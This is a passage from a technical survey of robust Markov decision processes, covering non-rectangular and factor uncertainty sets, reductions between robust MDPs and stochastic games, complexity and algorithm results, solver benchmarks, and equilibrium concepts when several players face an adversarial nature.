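where $r$ stands for $r(s,a,s')$. With $j=0$ only the first term remains. The planner's choice may depend on $j$ as well as on the state, which amounts to solving an (s,a)-rectangular game with $k+1$ copies of every state. Nature sees the action before it decides whether to deviate, so the planner doesn't have to randomise.

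The interval example shows how $k$ controls the pessimism. Suppose the estimated probabilities for action $a$ are 0.5 for the target, 0.2 for the trap and 0.3 for a return to the start. A deviation lets nature replace these with (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) once.

| Deviations left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching the target | 0.714 | 0.614 | 0.584 | 0.575 | 0.571 |

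Most of the harm comes from the first deviation, because many plays end before nature can use a second.

In 2016 the same three researchers generalised the idea to k-rectangular sets, for problems with a finite horizon in which play visits each state at most once. Nature's past choices may restrict what it can do in the remaining states. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, these restrictions can leave at most $k$ different sets of options. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, and a set that allows at most $K$ deviations has $k=K+1$. The planner labels each state with the set of options nature has left, so an ordinary recursion needs at most $k$ copies of each state.

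Suppose, for example, that the planner makes ten trips and the same one of two roads is open every time. The label is "either", "left" or "right", so $k=3$. In this model nature sees the planner's choice before choosing which road is open, so it blocks the first trip, and the planner gets through on the other nine. In general, if the truth lies in one of $\ell$ s-rectangular sets, the label has to record which of them are still possible, and there can be up to $2^\ell-1$ combinations.

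The weakness of both models is that the planner must observe the probabilities nature used as well as the resulting state. A planner who lands in the trap can rarely tell whether the chance of landing there was 0.2 or 0.3. Grand-Clément calls this requirement an important limitation and adds that it is unclear how to extend k-rectangularity to an infinite horizon.

### Factors shared by many states

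Vineet Goyal and Grand-Clément's factor model, in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), links states through a small number of common causes. Every transition distribution is a weighted average of $m$ factors $w_1,\dots,w_m$, each of which is itself a distribution over next states:

$$P(s,a,\cdot)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i(s,a)\,w_i,\qquad w_i\in\mathcal W_i.$$

The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, and nature picks each factor independently from its own set. Changing one factor changes the transitions in every state that gives it weight. If the reward $r(s,a)$ does not depend on the next state, the value satisfies

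$$v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^m u_i(s,a)\min_{w\in\mathcal W_i}\sum_{s'}w(s')v(s')\Big].$$

In this model, nature does best by making each factor lead to states with low values, and the same choice is best wherever the factor appears. The planner has a pure stationary optimal strategy, as in the (s,a)-rectangular case. The swapping example with $p$ in $[0,1]$ requires randomising, so it does not fit this model.

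The condition on rewards is essential. In an ordinary MDP, one can replace a reward that depends on the next state by its average, but in a robust MDP that average depends on what nature chooses. The stay-or-move game has only one factor, and memory helps because the rewards depend on the next state. Grand-Clément also shows, with a proof he found using ChatGPT, that computing a worst case is NP-hard with one factor and rewards that depend on the next state.

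The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest clique in an undirected graph, where a clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. Nature chooses one distribution $p$ over the vertices, and the next vertex is drawn from it at every step. The planner receives 1 if the new vertex is the same as the last one or is not joined to it, and 0 otherwise. If the largest clique has $\omega$ vertices, nature can spread $p$ evenly over it, and the planner then scores only when the same vertex comes up twice in a row, which has probability $1/\omega$. A theorem of Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus shows that nature cannot do better, so the planner's worst-case expected reward per step is $1/\omega$, which gives the size of the largest clique.

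Grand-Clément proves that when the condition on rewards holds, every stationary strategy has the same worst case over the factor set as over its (s,a)-rectangular extension, in which nature chooses separately for each state and action from the distributions that the factors allow there. Linking nature's choices through the factors therefore does not improve the worst case of any stationary strategy. A factor model can still give a better guarantee if pooling data across states produces tighter sets for the factors than separate estimates would.

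### Algorithms for linked sets

Recent algorithms are slow, give only approximate answers, or work only for uncertainty sets of certain shapes. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* presents a slow randomised search that finds a strategy's true worst case, and a faster deterministic method whose error grows with a measure of how far the set is from rectangular.

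*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restricts the uncertainty sets to balls around the estimated model, so nature has one budget for all states and actions together. The paper shows that the general hardness result does not apply to these sets, and gives an efficient method for computing a strategy's worst case. The Hamiltonian cycle proof requires a separate condition on every vertex, and a single budget cannot impose those conditions.

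Links between uncertain rewards are easier to handle if the transition probabilities are known. A strategy then determines the discounted frequency of each action in each state, and the payoff is linear in these frequencies. If nature can change the rewards by a total distance of at most $\beta$, the worst-case payoff is the estimated payoff minus $\beta$ times a suitable norm of the frequencies. This penalty is largest for strategies that rely on a few states and actions. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) uses this result to build an algorithm whose distance from the optimum after $k$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/k$.

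A finite list of possible reward functions is also manageable when the transitions are known, because the planner can choose the frequencies by linear programming. But the problem becomes hard when the transitions are uncertain too, even if that uncertainty is (s,a)-rectangular. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that with a finite (s,a)-rectangular set of transitions and a finite list of linked cost functions, it is NP-hard to find a strategy within a distance of the optimum that depends only on the discount factor.

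### Why rectangularity is hard to avoid

Theorems from 2026, collected in Grand-Clément's notes, show that these difficulties arise whenever rectangularity fails. For a closed and bounded set that contains all mixtures of its members, the robust Bellman equation gives the right value for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular.

The reason is already visible at $\gamma=0$. The equation computes the worst case separately in each state, and a starting distribution then averages the results. The average is correct only if a single member of the set is worst in every state. In the game with states A and B, $p=1$ is worst in A and $p=0$ is worst for a bet in B, so a planner who always bets does better than the average of the separate worst cases. Whenever a convex set is not a product over states, some choice of rewards produces such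 a conflict.

A second theorem concerns strategies instead of equations. Suppose there are at least two states and two actions, and nature chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. If, for all rewards and discount factors, the planner has a single strategy that is optimal for every starting distribution, then the set must be s-rectangular. This holds even if the planner can use memory. If that strategy can always be pure, the set must be (s,a)-rectangular.

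Both theorems require good behaviour for all possible rewards, so they do not rule out models that restrict the rewards. In the factor model, for example, rewards cannot depend on the next state. Grand-Clément describes other such models, including a set that is s-rectangular in some states and built from factors in the rest. In each of them, a stationary strategy again has the same worst case over the set as over a rectangular extension of it, and he suggests that it may be easier to work with rectangular sets from the start.

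## Robust MDPs and stochastic games shown equivalent, 2023 to 2026

With an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set, a robust MDP looks like a turn-based game. The planner picks an action, nature sees it and picks a distribution, and chance draws the next state. Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, pointed out the resemblance in 2005. One difficulty in formalizing it is that players in a game like Condon's have finitely many moves, while nature can usually pick from infinitely many distributions. Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games*, gave the first formal proof that robust MDPs with polytopic sets reduce to finite turn-based games.

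### From a robust MDP to a game

The translation has three steps.

1. Keep every state $s$ of the robust MDP as a state of the planner, with the same actions.
2. For every state $s$ and action $a$, add a new state $(s,a)$ that belongs to nature. Choosing $a$ in $s$ always leads there.
3. At $(s,a)$, give nature one move for each corner of $\mathcal P(s,a)$. Chance then draws the next state from the distribution at that corner.

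In the earlier interval example, action $a$ leads to the target with probability 0.4 to 0.6, to the trap with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and back to the start with probability 0.2 to 0.4. The distributions within these limits form a hexagon, whose corners are nature's six moves after $a$: (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The first is the worst for the planner. Restricting nature to the corners does not weaken it, because it can produce every other distribution in the hexagon by randomising. For example, a fair coin toss between the first and fourth moves gives the midpoints of the three intervals, (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

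The game takes two steps where the robust MDP takes one. This makes no difference to reachability, but it does affect rewards. If the planner's moves pay nothing and nature's moves pay the original rewards, the game pays $0, r_0, 0, r_1, \dots$, and with a discount factor $\beta$ the total is

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\beta^{2t+1}r_t=\beta\sum_{t\ge0}(\beta^2)^t r_t.$$

A robust MDP with $\gamma=0.81$ therefore becomes a game with discount factor 0.9, whose payoffs are 0.9 times as large. At $\gamma=0.9$ the game would need the irrational factor $\sqrt{0.9}$, which a program cannot represent exactly, so Latha and colleagues state this direction for discount factors that are squares of fractions. Discounting only at nature's moves also avoids the problem.

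The zero rewards at nature's moves halve the long-run average payoff, so Chatterjee and colleagues double the original reward at each of the planner's moves.

Liggett and Lippman's theorem now applies to robust MDPs with (s,a)-rectangular polytopic sets. Both sides have pure stationary optimal strategies for discounted rewards, long-run averages and reachability, and nature's strategy picks one corner of the uncertainty set for each state and action. A static nature can therefore do as much harm as a dynamic one. The 2005 contraction argument for this result works only for discounted rewards.

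### From a game to a robust MDP

In October 2026, Latha and colleagues gave the reverse translation for turn-based games in which the players alternate. The maximiser's states become planner states with known transition probabilities. Each minimiser state becomes a state in which the planner has a single dummy action. Its uncertainty set is the polytope spanned by the distributions of the minimiser's moves there, so nature makes the minimiser's choice.

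In the game, a reward may depend on the minimiser's move, but in the robust MDP it can depend only on the state, the action and the next state. Latha and colleagues therefore label each next state with the minimiser's last move. Two moves that lead to the same state in the game now lead to differently labelled copies of it, so their rewards can differ. A play has the same number of steps in both models, so the rewards and the discount factor do not change.

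The two-vertex game from the discussion of stopping rules can be written as a robust MDP. In the game, the maximiser at $s$ can go to $t$ or leave with a 0.5 chance of reaching the target, and the minimiser at $t$ can go back to $s$ or leave with a 0.9 chance. In the robust MDP, the planner has no real choice at $t$. Nature picks $x$ between 0 and 1, and play moves to the target with probability $0.9x$, to the trap with probability $0.1x$ and back to $s$ with probability $1-x$. Nature's best choice is $x=0$, and both states are worth 0.5, as in the game.

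*Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026), from the same group, had shown a two-way equivalence for a family of logical objectives that includes reachability. The October paper extends the equivalence to rewards.

### Preserving the whole distribution of payoffs

Latha and colleagues prove that, for every strategy of the planner, nature can produce exactly the same probability distributions of the payoff in both models, apart from a constant factor such as the $\beta$ above. This is stronger than equality of values, and it matters to a planner who cares about risk. If one strategy always yields 1 and another yields 0 or 2 with equal probability, both have an expected payoff of 1, so a translation that preserved only expected values could fail to distinguish them.

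The theorem covers every risk measure that depends only on the payoff's distribution. One example is conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. At $\alpha=0.1$ it is 1 for the first strategy and 0 for the second. Another is the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, which at $\lambda=0.5$ is 1 for the first strategy and 0.5 for the second. A third is entropic risk, $\frac1\theta\log\mathbb E[e^{\theta X}]$ for a payoff $X$, which gives extra weight to low payoffs when $\theta$ is negative.

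The constant factor can change a parameter of the risk measure. If the translation multiplies payoffs by $c$, it multiplies their variance by $c^2$, so a weight $\lambda$ on the variance in the robust MDP becomes $\lambda/c$ in the game:

$$\mathbb E[cX]-\frac{\lambda}{c}\operatorname{Var}(cX)=c\big(\mathbb E[X]-\lambda\operatorname{Var}(X)\big).$$

Conditional value-at-risk needs no such correction.

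The reverse translation also shows that robust MDPs are at least as hard as simple stochastic games. For expected values this is immediate. For the risk measures, Latha and colleagues assign a reward of $w$ once, when play enters the target. The total reward is $w$ with some probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the risk measure is a function of $p$ alone. If this function increases with $p$, comparing the risk measure with a threshold shows whether $p$ exceeds 1/2.

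Conditional value-at-risk does not always increase with the probability $p$ of reaching the target, since at $\alpha=0.1$ it is 0 for every $p$ up to 0.9. Adding a first random move that sends play straight to the target with probability 0.9 fixes this. The probability of reaching the target becomes $0.9+0.1p$, and the conditional value-at-risk becomes exactly $wp$.

These lower bounds hold for total rewards and long-run averages under all the measures above, and for discounted rewards under the expected value. For total rewards under the mean-variance measure, Latha and colleagues' summary of earlier work lists a stronger lower bound: the problem is EXPTIME-hard even when the probabilities are known. They leave open the upper bounds for mean-variance and conditional value-at-risk in robust MDPs.

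### Listed corners and unlisted corners

For expected long-run averages, Chatterjee and colleagues concluded directly from the translation that deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold is in NP and coNP, and that Ludwig's randomised algorithm does this in subexponential time. The algorithms of late 2026 improve on both results. If the input lists the corners, the game is only slightly larger than the robust MDP, so OpenAI's October algorithm solves the game in quasipolynomial time and the November methods solve it in polynomial time.

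An interval set is described by lower and upper limits on each probability, but it can have exponentially many corners. Suppose an action has 20 possible next states, each with a probability between 0.025 and 0.075. These limits are only 40 numbers, but the set has 184,756 corners, because at each corner ten probabilities are at the upper limit and ten are at the lower. With 100 next states and limits of 0.005 and 0.015, there are about $10^{29}$ corners. If the input has to list every corner, an algorithm that is quasipolynomial in the input length $L$ is not quasipolynomial in the size of the robust MDP. For example, if $L$ is about $2^m$ for $m$ next states, then a running time of $2^{(\log L)^2}$ is about $2^{m^2}$.

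The algorithms that treat the game's equation as a black box do not need the list of corners. Soleymani and Farina's method and the market search of November 2026 only evaluate the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation, which for polytopes takes at most one linear programme per state and action. For the long-run average and for reachability, one first discounts with a $\gamma$ very close to 1. How close it must be depends on the number of states and the number of digits in the corners' probabilities, but not on the number of corners. The final rounding to exact values also depends only on those digits. Robust MDPs with (s,a)-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities therefore have polynomial-time algorithms for all three objectives, with the same impractically large exponent as before.

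This changes what several hardness results from the same year imply. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, showed that the discounted problem is at least as hard as parity games when $\gamma$ is part of the input. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) showed that the problem with parity objectives is in NP and coNP for uncertainty sets described by linear constraints, and that it is as hard as stochastic parity games. The paper noted in August that a polynomial-time algorithm would settle a long-standing open problem. Since November, these reductions are no longer evidence that robust MDPs are intractable.

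### When nature can remove a transition

As seen with the interval models, a lower limit of 0 can change a reachability value from 1 to 0. If each attempt to leave a room succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.2, the value is 1, but if the interval is 0 to 0.2, the value is 0. Data can rarely establish which interval is right. Even if the true probability is 0.001, 1,000 attempts will all fail with probability 0.37.

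The usual remedy is to assume that all distributions in $\mathcal P(s,a)$ have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to the same next states. The positive lower bounds that He and Parker require for intervals are one case of this. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call the assumption constant support. It is realistic when the planner knows the structure of the system and only the probabilities are uncertain.

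Some statistical sets satisfy the assumption automatically once there is enough data. For example, the 95% relative entropy set for an action with three outcomes and 100 trials has a limit $t$ of about 0.030. To remove a next state with observed frequency $q$, nature needs a relative entropy of at least $-\log(1-q)$. This is 0.0202 for a state seen twice and about 0.0305 for one seen three times, so nature can remove the first but not the second.

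The assumption has two main benefits. The first is that a worst model exists whenever the sets are closed. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that this can fail without the assumption. In their example, the planner has only one action. Nature picks a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and play moves to a bad state with probability $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, moves to a safe state with probability $\alpha^2$, and otherwise stays put. If $\alpha$ is positive, play eventually leaves, and it ends in the bad state with probability $1-\alpha$. No choice of $\alpha$ is worst for the planner, because this probability approaches 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0, but at $\alpha=0$ play never leaves and the planner is safe.

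With discounting, nature does have a best choice in this example, which is

$$\alpha=\frac{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}{1+\sqrt{1-\gamma}}.$$

This is also the probability with which the runner should run in discounted hide-or-run. It tends to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the worst discounted models converge to one that does the planner no harm.

The second benefit is that iteration from above becomes simple again. High estimates get stuck in end components, the sets of states where play can remain for ever. Under the constant-support assumption, only the planner can keep play inside such a set, so a program can merge the set into a single state, as in an ordinary MDP. But in the robust version of the two-vertex game, nature can decide whether play leaves $t$ because it can choose $x=0$, so merging is as unsafe as in the game itself.

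The translation into a finite game does not need the constant-support assumption, so the stopping rules for turn-based games still work without it when the polytope's corners are listed. When they are not listed, Meggendorfer and colleagues give methods with a sound stopping rule for maximising total rewards and for reaching a target at the lowest expected cost. For long-run averages and for minimising total rewards, their methods may have to go through all possible supports, of which there can be exponentially many, but they conjecture that this is avoidable. Under the weaker assumption that the planner knows a positive lower limit on the probability of every transition that does occur, the problem reduces to the constant-support case.

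### Long-run averages

Earlier algorithms for robust long-run averages often required the model to be unichain, which roughly means that play settles into the same group of states whatever the two sides do. Others worked only when the uncertainty sets were intervals or L1 balls. Chatterjee and colleagues' robust polytopic policy iteration needs neither restriction. It solves the discounted game at $\gamma=1/2$ by strategy iteration, then tests whether the resulting pair of strategies is also optimal for the long-run average. The test computes the planner's best average against nature's fixed strategy, and the average when nature replies optimally to the planner's fixed strategy. If the two averages are equal, the strategies are optimal. Otherwise, the algorithm moves $\gamma$ halfway to 1 and repeats. It must stop, because in a finite turn-based game the optimal strategies no longer change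 once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that when the uncertainty set is closed and (s,a)-rectangular, even if it is not a polytope, the planner always has a pure stationary strategy that is optimal for the long-run average. The proof approximates nature's options by a polytope. For each of the finitely many pure stationary strategies, one can pick a model in which it earns within $\varepsilon$ of its worst case. If nature may choose, for each state and action, only mixtures of the distributions in these models, its options form a polytope, so some pure stationary strategy is optimal against them. Restoring nature's other options lowers that strategy's guarantee by at most $\varepsilon$ and cannot raise what any other strategy guarantees. Since there are finitely many pure stationary strategies, one of them must be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for arbitrarily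 small $\varepsilon$, so it is exactly optimal.

The same paper shows that static and dynamic nature remain equally harmful in this setting, and that the order of commitment does not matter. Only nature can lack an optimal strategy, as in the example with $\alpha$.

These guarantees no longer hold for s-rectangular sets, even if the sets are polytopes. One counterexample is hide-or-run, which has a value of 1 that no strategy attains. It becomes an s-rectangular model if nature picks the probability that the thrower waits and this probability is the same whether the planner hides or runs.

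In other s-rectangular models, an optimal strategy exists but is not stationary. In the Big Match with a static nature, a stationary planner can guarantee only 0. A planner who tosses a fair coin once, and then either stops immediately or never stops, guarantees 1/2, because if nature plays right with probability $p$ in every round, stopping earns $1-p$ and continuing earns $p$ per step. This plan fails against a dynamic nature, which can play right in the first round and left in every later round.

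### Strategies that stay optimal as discounting fades

A long-run average ignores anything that happens in finite time, such as a patient's condition this month. Blackwell optimality is stricter and requires a single strategy to be optimal for every discount factor above some threshold. Such a strategy always exists when the probabilities are known or lie in (s,a)-rectangular polytopes.

Grand-Clément and colleagues found that a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist for other closed convex sets, even (s,a)-rectangular ones. In their variant of the example with $\alpha$, the planner has two actions. As $\gamma$ rises, nature's worst choice for each action moves along the curved edge of that action's uncertainty set. The two edges cross infinitely often, so the better action keeps switching as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

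However, the switching matters less as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Some pure stationary strategy is, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for all $\gamma$ close enough to 1, when the discounted payoff is multiplied by $(1-\gamma)$. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the pure stationary strategies with this property are exactly those that are optimal for the long-run average.

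They also show that the switching must end if the uncertainty sets are definable, meaning that one can describe them with polynomials and exponentials, possibly using extra variables. A definable function of one variable has only finitely many stretches on which it rises, falls or stays constant. When the uncertainty sets are definable, the difference between two strategies' worst-case values is a definable function of $\gamma$, so it can change sign only finitely often. Interval sets, L1 and L2 balls, relative entropy sets and Wasserstein balls (which limit how much probability nature may move and how far) are all definable, so the counterexample is unlikely to arise in practice.

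| Closed uncertainty set | Discounted | Long-run average | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular, definable | pure stationary | pure stationary | pure stationary |
| (s,a)-rectangular, any | pure stationary | pure stationary | may not exist |
| s-rectangular, convex | stationary, may have to randomise | may not exist or may need memory | may not exist |

These existence results do not determine how close to 1 the discount factor has to be. Grand-Clément and colleagues leave finding a computable bound for definable sets as an open question.

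### Strongly polynomial bounds at a fixed discount factor

When $\gamma$ is fixed, Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick's theorem makes strategy iteration strongly polynomial for finite games. For robust MDPs, the theorem keeps the number of rounds small because the planner has few actions, but it doesn't bound the time each round takes. Each round has to evaluate a strategy by solving an MDP in which nature's actions are the corners of the uncertainty set. In January 2026, *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs* proved a strongly polynomial bound for $L_\infty$ balls, which limit the change in every probability by the same amount. In April, Suilen and Pérez showed how to evaluate a strategy with a linear programme of polynomial size. This gives a polynomial bound, though not a strongly polynomial one, for all (s,a)-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities.

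Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, put these results into one framework in October. For $S$ states and $A$ pairs of a state and an action, they show that the number of arithmetic operations is at most proportional to

$$(A-S+1)\big[(1+G)(S^3+C_{\text{in}})+C_{\text{out}}\big].$$

The first factor comes from the number of times the planner's strategy can change. $G$ controls how many rounds it takes to evaluate one strategy. In each round, the algorithm solves a linear system, which takes about $S^3$ operations, and finds nature's worst distribution for one action per state, which takes $C_{\text{in}}$ operations. Improving the strategy requires finding nature's worst distribution for every action, which takes $C_{\text{out}}$ operations. Zhong and Ye bound $G$, $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$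 for L1 balls, weighted L1 balls, general intervals and Wasserstein balls, so the algorithm is strongly polynomial for all of them.

Zhong and Ye also show that, for a fixed discount factor, a single linear programme can represent a robust MDP exactly. Their programme encodes a run of policy iteration. Because the discount factor is fixed, they know in advance how many rounds are enough and can write the steps of every round as linear constraints on additional variables. The programme has polynomial size, and its solutions give the optimal value and all optimal stationary strategies. The usual linear programme for an ordinary MDP does not extend to robust MDPs. It finds the smallest numbers $v$ that satisfy one linear inequality for each state and action. In a robust MDP, each inequality only has to hold for nature's worst distribution. Two lists of numbers can satisfy it with different distributions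 while their average satisfies it with none, so the solutions need not form a convex set, as those of a linear programme must.

They also showed that any linear programme can be turned into a robust MDP of this kind, even at a fixed discount factor. A strongly polynomial algorithm for all polyhedral sets was therefore impossible until there was one for linear programming. OpenAI's algorithm of 24 November provided one, and applying it to Zhong and Ye's programme solves the whole class in strongly polynomial time.

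Curved sets are harder. Suppose an action leads to three states worth 0, 0 and 1, with estimated probabilities of 1/3 each, and nature can move the distribution by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1. The worst-case expected value is

$$\tfrac13-0.1\sqrt{\tfrac23}\approx0.252,$$

which is irrational after a single step. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows that for general $L_p$ balls the exact problem is at least as hard as comparing sums of $p$-th roots, and gives $\exists\mathbb R$ as an upper bound. Irrational values also rule out Zhong and Ye's kind of linear programme for s-rectangular sets, since a linear programme with rational data has a rational optimal value.

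### What solvers can handle

For discounted rewards, practical progress came from solving nature's problem without a general-purpose linear programming solver. In *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020) showed how to do this for weighted L1 balls in little more time than it takes to solve an ordinary MDP. They report that their methods are many orders of magnitude faster than value iteration with a linear programming solver.

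Chatterjee and colleagues tested their policy iteration algorithm for long-run averages on a frozen lake, a grid on which an agent slips sideways at random and gets stuck permanently if it falls into a hole. Nature can raise the probability of moving to one neighbouring cell by up to 0.2. On a 7 by 7 grid with the holes replaced by walls, their algorithm took 17 seconds and an earlier value iteration method took 3,348 seconds. With holes, which the earlier method could not handle, their algorithm took 231 seconds on a 10 by 10 grid. On a second family of models, another value iteration method was faster than theirs, but it works only for unichain models without fixed cycles.

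Their program writes out the whole game, which limits the size of the models it can handle even when the sets have few corners. In the second family, nature replaces the estimated distribution with any distribution it chooses a fixed share of the time, so each set has only one corner per state. But with 100 states and 110 actions, the lists of corners still contain about 110 million probabilities.

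Meggendorfer and colleagues do not construct the game explicitly. Their program computes nature's reply whenever an update needs it, using sorting when the uncertainty sets are intervals or L1 balls. It updates lower and upper bounds on the value until they are within $10^{-6}$ of each other. They ran both programs on the same computer, with a limit of 15 minutes.

| Model | Game written out (seconds) | Game left implicit (seconds) |
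|---|---|---|
| Lake, 10 by 10, with holes | 26 | under 1 |
| Lake, 15 by 15, with walls | 136 | under 1 |
| Lake, 15 by 15, with holes | over 900 | 2 |
| Lake, 100 by 100, with holes | over 900 | 12 |
| Second family, 75 states | 70 | under 1 |
| Second family, 100 states | out of memory | under 1 |

Part of the gap arises because the older program is in Python and the newer one in Java, but Meggendorfer and colleagues attribute most of it to the work of writing out the game, which grows much faster with the size of the model.

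PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic systems, is a closer rival. It also avoids constructing the game explicitly, but it accepts only intervals and stops when its estimates change little, which can be far too early. The comparison used total rewards on standard models with added intervals.

| Model | States | Actions | PRISM (seconds) | With guaranteed bounds (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
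| firewire | 46,878 | 92,144 | 111 | 78 |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 90,000 | 25 | 52 |
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 82,944 | 68 | 60 |
| brp | 217,155 | 217,155 | 40 | 88 |

Computing the guarantee at most roughly doubled the running time, about as expected for two bounds instead of one. Meggendorfer and colleagues also solved models with more than a million states in under a minute, and handled L2 balls, which have no corners to list.

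## Several players and nature together, 2006 to 2026

It is clear whom nature opposes when there is a single planner, but not when there are several players, because transition probabilities that hurt one player may help another. Researchers have given four answers since 2006. Which strategies form an equilibrium depends on the answer chosen, and under the strictest one there may be no equilibrium.

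### Whom nature opposes

Let $\sigma=(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ be a pair of strategies, and call each member $P$ of the uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ a model. Write $u_i(\sigma,P)$ for player $i$'s expected payoff, and $u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i},P)$ for its payoff if it alone switches to $\sigma_i'$.

In a zero-sum game, nature can side with player 2. Player 1 can then guarantee

$$\sup_{\sigma_1}\ \inf_{\sigma_2}\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal P}\ u_1(\sigma,P).$$

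If the players' interests are not directly opposed, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. One way to add nature is to let each player fear its own worst case. Then $\sigma$ is an equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative $\sigma_i'$,

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}u_i(\sigma,P)\ \ge\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i},P).$$

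Alternatively, a single nature minimises the players' total payoff. After each combination of actions it picks the distribution that makes $u_1+u_2$ smallest, which gives one model $P^*$, and the condition becomes

$$u_i(\sigma,P^*)\ \ge\ u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i},P^*).$$

The strictest definition requires $\sigma$ to be an equilibrium whatever the model:

$$u_i(\sigma,P)\ \ge\ u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i},P)\qquad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal P.$$

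These definitions give different results in the following one-step game, which extends an example by He and Parker. Each cell gives player 1's expected payoff and then player 2's.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Player 1 plays B | $2q$, 0.7 | $2p$, $1-p$ |

Nature picks $p$ between 0.2 and 0.4 and, independently, $q$ between 0.1 and 0.6.

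| Nature's role | Result |
|---|---|
| sides with player 2, who only wants player 1's payoff to be low | value 0.36 |
| gives each player a separate worst case | (A, A) is the only pure equilibrium |
| minimises the total payoff | (A, A) and (B, B) are the pure equilibria |
| may pick any model, and the equilibrium must survive | no equilibrium |

At (B, B) the total is $1+p$, so a nature that minimises it picks $p=0.2$. Player 2 then gets 0.8 and has no reason to switch to A for 0.7. But if player 2 assumes its own worst case, $p=0.4$, it expects only 0.6 and switches. At (A, A) player 1 gets 1. A player who considers only worst cases would not switch to B, because that could give as little as 0.2, but in a model with $q=0.6$ switching would give 1.2.

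Under the strictest definition, an equilibrium may not exist even if the players can randomise. With $q=0.6$, B is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so an equilibrium for every model must have player 1 always play B. Player 2's best response is then B if $p=0.2$ and A if $p=0.4$, so no single strategy is best in both cases.

### Separate worst cases

In 2006, Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas introduced the version with separate worst cases for one-shot games, calling it robust game theory. Earlier work on games with unknown payoffs mostly followed John Harsanyi, whose players hold probabilistic beliefs about one another's types. Bernhard and Knoll (2020), in *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage*, explain that taking the worst case over types makes those beliefs unnecessary. Aghassi and Bertsimas proved that their equilibrium always exists in a finite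 game with bounded uncertainty. Their definition is also more tolerant than the strictest one, which requires $\sigma$ to be an equilibrium in every model. Any such $\sigma$ also satisfies their definition, as taking the minimum over $P$ on both sides shows.

Bernhard and Knoll's own method combines the two approaches, treating the other agents' behaviour as nature. Their automated car keeps beliefs over several broad types of driver and assumes the worst behaviour within each type. Dividing drivers into more types makes the car less cautious. In simulations of crossing an intersection and changing lanes, the method did as well as a planner that knew the other drivers' true behaviour.

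Erim Kardeş, Fernando Ordóñez and Randolph Hall extended the idea to discounted stochastic games in 2011 and proved that equilibria exist there as well. The proof can combine the contraction argument with the fixed-point theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, which John Nash had used for ordinary games. Suppose the uncertainty sets are closed and nature chooses separately for each state and each joint action $a$, meaning one action per player. If the other players' stationary strategies are fixed, player $i$ faces a robust MDP with the equation

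$$v_i(s)=\max_{x}\sum_a x(a_i)\,\sigma_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\Big[r_i(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v_i(s')\Big],$$

where $x$ is a mixture of player $i$'s actions. The right-hand side is a contraction, so there is exactly one solution, and it varies continuously with the other players' strategies. The best replies are the mixtures that attain the maximum in every state. There is always at least one, any mixture of two best replies is a best reply, and a limit of best replies is a best reply to the limit of the other players' strategies. These are the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, which then gives a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others.

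The same proof fails if the strategies must form an equilibrium in every model. A best reply would then have to be optimal in all models at once, and such a strategy may not exist.

In 2020 Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues introduced a separate worst case for each player into multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Their model is called a robust Markov game, because researchers in that field call stochastic games Markov games. Zhang and colleagues also proposed a learning algorithm that converges under certain conditions.

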